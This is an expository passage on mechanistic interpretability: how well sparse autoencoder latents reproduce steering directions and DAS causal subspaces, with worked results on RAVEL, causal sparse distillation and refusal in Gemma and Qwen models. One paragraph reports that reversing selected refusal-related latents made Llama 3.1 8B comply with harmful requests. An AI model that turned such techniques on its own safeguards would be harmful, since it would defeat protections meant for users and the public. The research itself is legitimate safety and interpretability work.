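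An atom fails as a direction when adding it doesn't change the intended output, which to first order means that Jd is small or points the wrong way. None of the five inert matches failed in this sense. A researcher can test for both failures by checking whether the latent fires when the feature is present and, separately, adding the atom with the correct sign when the feature is absent.

A latent can also stay off because TopK selects other latents instead. When Bal ran the same code on Windows instead of Linux, the poor SAE gained a fourth inert match of this kind, with a cosine of 0.924, because tiny rounding differences changed which latents TopK selected.

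The toy setting is unlikely to give realistic rates. Packing 22 features into eight dimensions encourages opposite pairs. SAEs for Gemma also often avoid this failure by learning an atom for each side of a line. Bal used one training run per SAE for the final counts and presented features only one at a time.

A small test on GPT-2 used 83 concepts, with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven of the difference-of-means directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with any atom. One of those seven matches was inert, but seven is too few to estimate how often such matches are inert. One atom was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary may lack separate atoms for these concepts, or the small prompt sets may have differed in some unrelated way.

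### How many latents affect the output

If later layers respond to only some directions, widening a dictionary might add many latents that fire but few that matter. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a layer's causal dimensionality as the effective rank of the average of JᵀJ over many inputs. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how strongly the output responds along different directions. If pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of their total, the effective rank is

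exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 10, and one dominant eigenvalue gives a value close to 1.

Sarkar and Deka didn't calculate this matrix, because of the computation required. They counted the latents whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a threshold, using SAEs of seven widths for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 200 texts. The estimate multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the output change. On 1,000 latents, its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the effects they measured by direct intervention. They set the threshold so that 2% of latents passed in the narrowest SAE and kept it fixed for the others:

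| Atoms | Latents above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The number of latents that fired grew 15.6-fold across this range, while the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold. The measured counts don't level off, and the last doubling of width raised the count by 87%. Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve that levels off at about 1,990 latents (95% interval 545 to 5,130), but the fit uses only four of the seven points.

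The slower growth also depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the original value, the number of causal latents grew 21-fold, faster than the number that fired, and the result failed Sarkar and Deka's preregistered robustness test. The number of causal latents also depends on sparsity. The SAEs in the table have similar numbers of active latents, but in a second set, where that number varied, the number of causal latents reached 28,801, more than ten times the number of dimensions.

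Many latents can share one direction, so the number of directions can't be inferred from the number of latents. Two of the paper's controls support this reading. In a synthetic test with 50 known causal directions, no atom in any of the 24 SAEs reached a cosine of 0.3 with any of them. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the decoder of the 16,384-atom SAE with random directions, 225 latents still passed the threshold, compared with 328 for the trained decoder. The count apparently depends more on how strongly latents fire than on where their atoms point.

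Setting the threshold at the top 2% in each model guaranteed that Gemma 2 2B and 9B would have the same number of causal latents, 328, at the same SAE width. A better comparison of the two model sizes applied the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model and found 336 causal latents, so the two models' scores have similar distributions.

Estimates of causal effect depend heavily on the text used. Earlier work identified 56 latents in the small model Pythia-70M that are involved in matching verbs to their subjects. On prompts that require subject-verb agreement, 55 of them were in the top 5% by estimated effect, but on general text the method found only about 4% of them. An average of JᵀJ over general text could likewise give almost no weight to directions that matter for refusal, so the average should use prompts like those the steering vector will be applied to.

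### Effects that change with the prompt

An atom is a fixed direction, but J changes with the prompt, so the same latent can affect the output differently from one prompt to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three SAE designs with about 65,000 latents each. It removed one latent at a time from an SAE's reconstruction in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits.

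A latent can be value-like, meaning it carries information such as a city's country, or pointer-like, meaning it helps with an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing a value-like latent might lower the same country's logit every time. A latent that helps with copying should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, depending on which word is being copied.

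Of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Effects with some low-dimensional structure, usually spanning several directions, were more common. They appeared in 14% of latents for the ReLU SAE, 30% for Matryoshka and 36% for TopK. Of 239 pointer-like latents, three had a single effect direction and another three had effects confined to a few dimensions. The rest had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the categories.

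The pointer-like latents still affect the model's accuracy. In one task, the model had to find a group of words in the prompt and give the label assigned to it. Removing nine such latents from the TopK SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had answered correctly, while removing similarly active random latents left it at 93.6% on average. A latent can therefore serve a consistent function even when its effect on particular tokens varies.

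These results may overstate how much the effects vary. Hoang and colleagues weight all logits equally when comparing changes, including those of tokens with almost no chance of appearing. A measure weighted by probability, like Picozzi's, might show more agreement. The study also covers only one layer of one model, and many latents fired in too few contexts to be classified.

If Dc equals v exactly, the two have the same effect on every prompt, however much that effect varies. Otherwise, the expansion leaves an error e whose effect changes with the prompt. In the two-coordinate example, 3d₁ failed because the first coordinate had little weight in J. On a prompt where the sensitivities were reversed, the effect of 3d₁ would match v's with a relative error of only 0.02. An expansion could therefore pass a test on a few similar prompts and fail on others.

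## Tests on causal variables found by other methods

A steering vector may lack a good short expansion because it includes differences between the prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Distributed alignment search (DAS) reduces this risk because it chooses a subspace by the effect of swapping its contents, without using an SAE. Researchers can then test whether a few SAE latents reproduce the effect of a swap that already works.

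### Separating a city's country from its continent

The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing another. For example, we might run a model on a prompt about Paris and replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the country with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. RAVEL's disentangle score averages how often the first fact changes correctly and how often the second stays the same.

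Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran this test on 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. They compared DAS with plain neurons and four public SAEs. To choose which neurons or latents to swap, they used differential binary masking (DBM). It gives every latent a weight for how much of its value comes from the other prompt, and training pushes these weights towards 0 or 1. These were the scores for changing the country:

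| What they swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

Scores for changing the continent were similar. Doing nothing would score about 50, because the continent would always stay the same and the country would almost never change. The best SAE and the neurons therefore both scored about halfway between doing nothing and a perfect score.

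Poor reconstruction explains part of this. At layer 1, replacing the activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, without any swap, cut the model's accuracy on these cities to 56%. But the OpenAI SAE preserved 95% of the model's knowledge and still fell far short of DAS.

These scores don't show how many latents a causal subspace needs. At layer 1, the OpenAI SAE's mask swapped about 70% of the active latents, which were only 1.5% of all latents. The swaps also relied on the encoder's coefficients, so a group of atoms could span the DAS subspace and still fail this test if the encoder didn't separate country from continent.

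A hand-built dictionary can show whether a short causal expansion is possible. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda built one for sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Anna". They wrote each activation as a sum of three vectors, one for each name and one for the order of the names. Replacing one vector edits one property of the sentence.

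So a three-term expansion with the right causal effect existed. SAEs trained on the same attention heads, with 1,024 latents for 64 dimensions, found interpretable features but gave less control over the model. Makelov and colleagues thought this was because some SAEs missed a causally important property when a slightly stronger one overshadowed it, and some split a two-valued property into many latents.

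Results on the *MIB* benchmark follow the same pattern across a wider range of tasks and models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on that benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions to locate the variable. If only a non-linear map can isolate a variable, there may be no causal direction to expand, and a better dictionary wouldn't help.

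### Causal sparse distillation

Causal sparse distillation (CSD) tests directly whether a few latents can do what a DAS subspace does. It uses the DAS subspace as a teacher and trains a student, limited to a small set of latents from a fixed SAE, to match the teacher's interventions. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* and *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, both ICML 2026 workshop papers, describe the method.

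Recovery is the student's performance divided by the teacher's. If swapping the DAS subspace gives the predicted output 90% of the time and the student's rate is 72%, recovery is 0.80. The analysis includes only cases where DAS works, since matching a teacher that fails would mean little.

The student has to match the effect of a swap. Recovery can therefore be high even when the atoms fit the subspace badly, if the part of the subspace they miss doesn't affect the later layers.

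Nobody knows which latents are the right ones in a real model, so *A Benchmarked Diagnostic* calibrates CSD on 16 synthetic cases with known supports. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen latents that are correct) and recall (the share of correct latents that the method chose):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The hard cases contain correlated distractors, which are latents that fire along with the right ones but don't belong to the support. A version of CSD with an ℓ₁ penalty chose exactly the right latents in these cases (F1 of 1.00). DBM and selection by difference of means both failed.

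A two-latent example suggests why. Suppose latent A controls the output, and latent B always fires with A at the same strength but has no effect. Their mean activations change equally, so a difference of means doesn't distinguish them. Training a mask only on the output doesn't favor excluding B either, because swapping both latents works as well as swapping A alone. With an ℓ₁ penalty, including B increases the loss without making the swap work better.

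This check is useful, but real dictionaries can be harder. If A and B have overlapping atoms and both affect the output, several mixtures of the two may match the teacher about equally well, and a penalty can then only favor the mixture it penalizes least.

### What predicts recovery

The main result covers combinations of model, location in the model and dictionary, from the Gemma and Qwen families. Two statistics of the decoder, computed before training the student, predicted recovery well. One is the cosine between the teacher's subspace and the span of the top K atoms. The other is the decoder's stable rank:

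stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of D, largest first. Stable rank measures how evenly the atoms spread over the available dimensions. It is 1 if all the atoms lie along one line and 2,304 if they spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions. For 16,384 random directions in that space, it is about 1,200.

To measure how well the two statistics predict recovery, the papers use leave-one-out R². Each case takes a turn at being left out, and a model fitted to the remaining cases predicts its recovery. If yᵢ is the true recovery, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average recovery, then

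R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The two statistics together predicted recovery with an R² of 0.89 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.95), so the typical prediction error was about a third of the standard deviation of recovery. Leaving out one case at a time is a fairly easy test, because cases from the same model may resemble one another. Leaving out all the cases from one model together still gave an R² of 0.80.

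Predictions from model size alone had an R² of −2.00, which means their squared errors were three times as large as those from guessing the average every time. This can happen when a line fitted to small models gives an extreme prediction for a much larger one, and the study includes a 27-billion-parameter model. The result is good evidence against a simple rule that larger models are easier or harder to decompose, but it doesn't show that size has no influence.

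### What this means for sparse recovery theory

Unlike coherence, spark and restricted isometry, the top-K cosine depends on the target, and it is mostly a test of whether a short expansion *exists*. If the teacher is a single direction whose cosine with the span of the top atoms is only 0.3, the best approximation from those atoms has a relative error of 0.95, and the student can succeed only if the later layers are insensitive to most of its error.

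Stable rank is closer to the classical conditions, but it concerns the average pair of atoms rather than the worst. When the atoms have unit length, the mean squared cosine between different atoms is at most

1 / stable rank

A high stable rank therefore keeps most cosines small, but a few atoms can still be nearly identical. If we replace one atom in a random dictionary with a copy of another, coherence and δ₂ both rise to 1, while stable rank hardly changes.

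Stable rank can also change much more than coherence. If we give 16,384 random atoms a shared component, so that a typical pair has a cosine of 0.1, stable rank falls from about 1,200 to about 10, but coherence rises only from about 0.12 to 0.21. The shared component could well make recovery harder. If a student used fifty of these atoms with equal positive coefficients, about 85% of the sum's squared length would lie along the shared direction, whatever variable the student was trying to change.

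The R² of 0.89 is for the two statistics together, so it doesn't show how much stable rank adds to the top-K cosine. It also doesn't test the classical conditions, because recovery doesn't require a unique code. If two different sets of latents reproduce the teacher equally well, recovery is high whichever set the student uses.

Testing the classical conditions requires measuring whether the student keeps choosing the same latents. Researchers could train it several times from different starting points and on different halves of the prompts, then calculate how much the chosen sets overlap. For each case, they could also compute the Babel function, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix for the union of two chosen sets, and the total in Tropp's exact recovery condition. If the theory is useful here, these numbers should predict the overlap in models left out of the fit better than the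 top-K cosine and stable rank alone.

A cleaner, synthetic version would build a teacher from exactly K atoms, so that a perfect expansion exists, and then gradually rotate some other atoms towards those K. Under the theory, recovery should stay high while F1 falls, because the student can match the teacher with the wrong latents.

### When random latents do just as well

Something similar happened with real dictionaries on RAVEL. CSD recovered much of the teacher's effect, but so did random sets of the same number of latents. The papers call these cases random-K degenerate and conclude that high recovery alone isn't evidence of meaningful selection. On multiple-choice questions, the selected latents did better than random ones at some sites. In a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS worked, but a small set of latents couldn't reproduce its effect.

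As calculated earlier, fifty atoms chosen without regard to the target capture only about 2.2% of its squared length in 2,304 dimensions. To move the activation by one unit along the target, the student has to add a vector about 6.8 units long, nearly all of it in other directions. Swapping random latents can still succeed if the later layers are mostly unaffected by the rest of that vector. A simpler explanation may also apply on RAVEL, where many latents could help identify a city, and changing enough of them might change the city's country in the model's answer.

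Other RAVEL results fit this pattern. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* froze parts of SAEs at random values, trained the rest, and found RAVEL scores competitive with those of fully trained SAEs. SAEs with atoms frozen in random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. For comparison, SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.72 in one set of runs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*.

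RAVEL can detect some broken SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shuffled the atoms of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, and separately tried a random SAE with a similar number of active latents. The original SAE scored 0.70, and the shuffled and random ones scored far lower. These results are compatible with the frozen-decoder ones. Training can adapt an encoder to random atoms that stay fixed, but shuffling the atoms of a finished SAE breaks the match between its encoder and decoder. RAVEL can therefore detect whether an SAE's parts work together, but it's a weaker test of whether the atoms are the network's own features.

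Random directions are also a weak baseline. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries by steering with a direction from each. All 15 directions did better than a random vector of the same length, but only two did better than a difference of means. Among dictionaries of the same width and sparsity, changing the random seed changed the result by up to 18.4 percentage points. Reconstruction error did not predict which dictionaries would steer well. A CSD result from a single dictionary may therefore depend a lot on that dictionary's training run.

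Features that recur across training runs still need to be compared with a random control. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders, which are SAE-like dictionaries shared by two models, on Qwen3-4B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The features specific to one model were reproducible across seeds, but in 100 paired tests, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of removing random features of matched magnitude.

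### Refusal: one direction, several latents

Refusal is a good worked example because several groups have decomposed it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it can't answer, usually with a sentence that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff". A linear probe could distinguish 147 refusals from 402 wrong answers using the activation just before the first word.

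Adding the probe's direction to the activation, at a dose slightly below the activation's own length, made the model open its answer like a refusal on 29 of 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly. Only about a third of these answers became full refusals. Forcing the first word without changing the activation produced full refusals at about the same rate. The direction therefore seems to control the opening word, after which the model generates text as usual.

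Kazei then searched for the direction's components in an SAE with 32,768 latents, of which 50 are active at a time. Kazei ranked the latents in three ways: by passing the direction through the encoder, by the cosine between the direction and each atom, and by how differently each latent fired on refusals and wrong answers. Encoders handle directions badly, so using several rankings was wise. Together, the rankings identified a group of latents for tone, including hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only latent 2191, which promotes the opening word "As", was in the top eight of all three.

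Adding the atom of latent 2191 alone changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening for all 30 test questions, at about half the dose the probe direction needed. The apology latent fired on 97% of refusals, but adding its atom never made the model open with an apology. Only latent 2191 had a full causal test, so the evidence for the other latents' roles is still mostly correlational.

The atom of latent 2191 fits the probe direction used for steering poorly. Their cosine is 0.25, so the atom captures about 6% of the direction's squared length and leaves a relative error of 0.97. This is a real example of what happened in the earlier two-coordinate network, where the atom with the low cosine had nearly the right effect. A researcher who required a good Euclidean fit would reject this one-atom expansion, even though it reproduces the change in the opening word.

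Kazei concludes that the probe direction works specifically through latent 2191, but other parts of the direction probably contribute too. The probe direction has a cosine of 0.25 with the latent's atom, so a push of 500 units along it includes 125 units along the atom. That push produced refusal openings on half of the wrongly answered questions, while a push of 200 units along the atom alone had no visible effect. The samples are small, however, and the two experiments may not be exactly comparable. A better test would be to remove the atom's component from the probe direction and repeat the push.

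The difference of means was no closer to the atom than the probes were. The directions that Kazei derived from the data, including the difference of means and the probes, had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.27 with the atom and with a vector optimised to produce refusal openings. The atom and the optimised vector had a cosine of 0.64 with each other. In this case, the directions that best describe how refusals differ from wrong answers are mostly not the ones that most efficiently cause a refusal opening. The SAE is limited because it was trained on the base version of the model and explains only half of the variance in these activations.

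Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that selecting latents by cosine can pick the wrong ones. They tried to make models comply with harmful requests by reversing the activations of chosen latents. This worked on Llama 3.1 8B but not on Gemma 2 2B when they chose the latents whose atoms had the highest cosines with the refusal direction.

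Ranking all latents by estimated effect also worked badly, because the estimate is based only on the first word of the answer. The best SAE method combined the two criteria, taking the ten best-aligned latents in each layer and then keeping the 20 with the largest estimated effects. Yeo and colleagues chose the latents using the same requests on which they tested them, so the results are stronger evidence that a small causal set exists for those requests than that it works on new ones.

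Larger sets of latents can fit refusal directions much better. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed differences of means for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes, declining to give professional advice and saying that a question is incomplete. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The team looked for latents that fired more often on refused prompts than on answered ones, kept the top-ranked latents for each kind of refusal, and summed their atoms, weighted by activation. The average cosine between this sum and the refusal direction ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

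That is far above the ceiling of about 0.3 for a random direction written with ten atoms, though an arbitrary difference of means would be a stricter baseline. It isn't surprising that the fit is better than in Qwen3-1.7B, because Joad and colleagues used several latents instead of one, differences of means instead of a probe, and SAEs trained on the same instruction-tuned model.

They also found a small core of latents common to many kinds of refusal, along with others that appear in only a few. Either the other latents matter, or the core has different weights for different kinds of refusal, because the expansions can't all be the same vector. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and an expansion with a cosine of 0.95 is 18 degrees from its target, so the expansions of two such directions must be at least 24 degrees apart.

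Steering with the average of ten latents' atoms made Gemma refuse 71 to 100% of harmful requests, while random latents had much weaker effects. But it also made Gemma refuse 65 to 100% of harmless requests, much as the original directions did. If two vectors both make a model refuse nearly everything, their similar refusal rates are weak evidence that they have the same effect. The wording of the refusals is more informative, because the original directions produced moral objections in some cases and confusion or reminders of being an AI in others. A good expansion should reproduce these differences too.

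### Whether the target is what it seems to be

So far, the DAS subspace has been the standard for judging the latents. There are good reasons to prefer it to a difference of means. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies how models keep track of facts that hold only in a certain context, such as a belief or a hypothetical. On Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a single DAS direction made the model report the value from the other context 96% of the time on average, compared with 59% for a difference of means and 56% for a random direction. We would therefore have learned almost nothing about how the model does the task from even a perfect sparse expansion of that difference of means.

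But DAS subspaces also depend on the researcher's choices. For example, *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers in text and images, chose the dimension of its subspace after comparing 16, 22 and 32. A larger subspace generally needs more atoms, so this choice can affect whether an expansion counts as short. If the extra dimensions have little effect on the output, CSD can leave them out, whereas a purely geometric fit would use atoms to fit them.

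More seriously, a subspace can pass its causal tests without representing the intended variable. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* applied DAS to three instruction-tuned language models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found a subspace for "arithmetic truth", and intervening on this subspace could correct the models' wrong judgments. On new examples, however, a probe of the subspace predicted the model's answer perfectly but predicted whether the statement was true no better than chance.

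This can happen because an interchange intervention tests only the model's output. Suppose the model answers "false" for one statement and "true" for another. Replacing the first statement's representation of truth with the second's should change the answer to "true", but so should replacing a signal that only sets the answer. The truth value and the answer always match on statements the model classifies correctly, so high intervention accuracy can't show which of the two was swapped.

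CSD would inherit this mistake. Even if its student matched the teacher perfectly, beat random latents and selected the same few latents in every run, a researcher might label those latents "truth" when they represent the model's answer. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to check whether the latents follow the facts or the model's answer on statements the model gets wrong.
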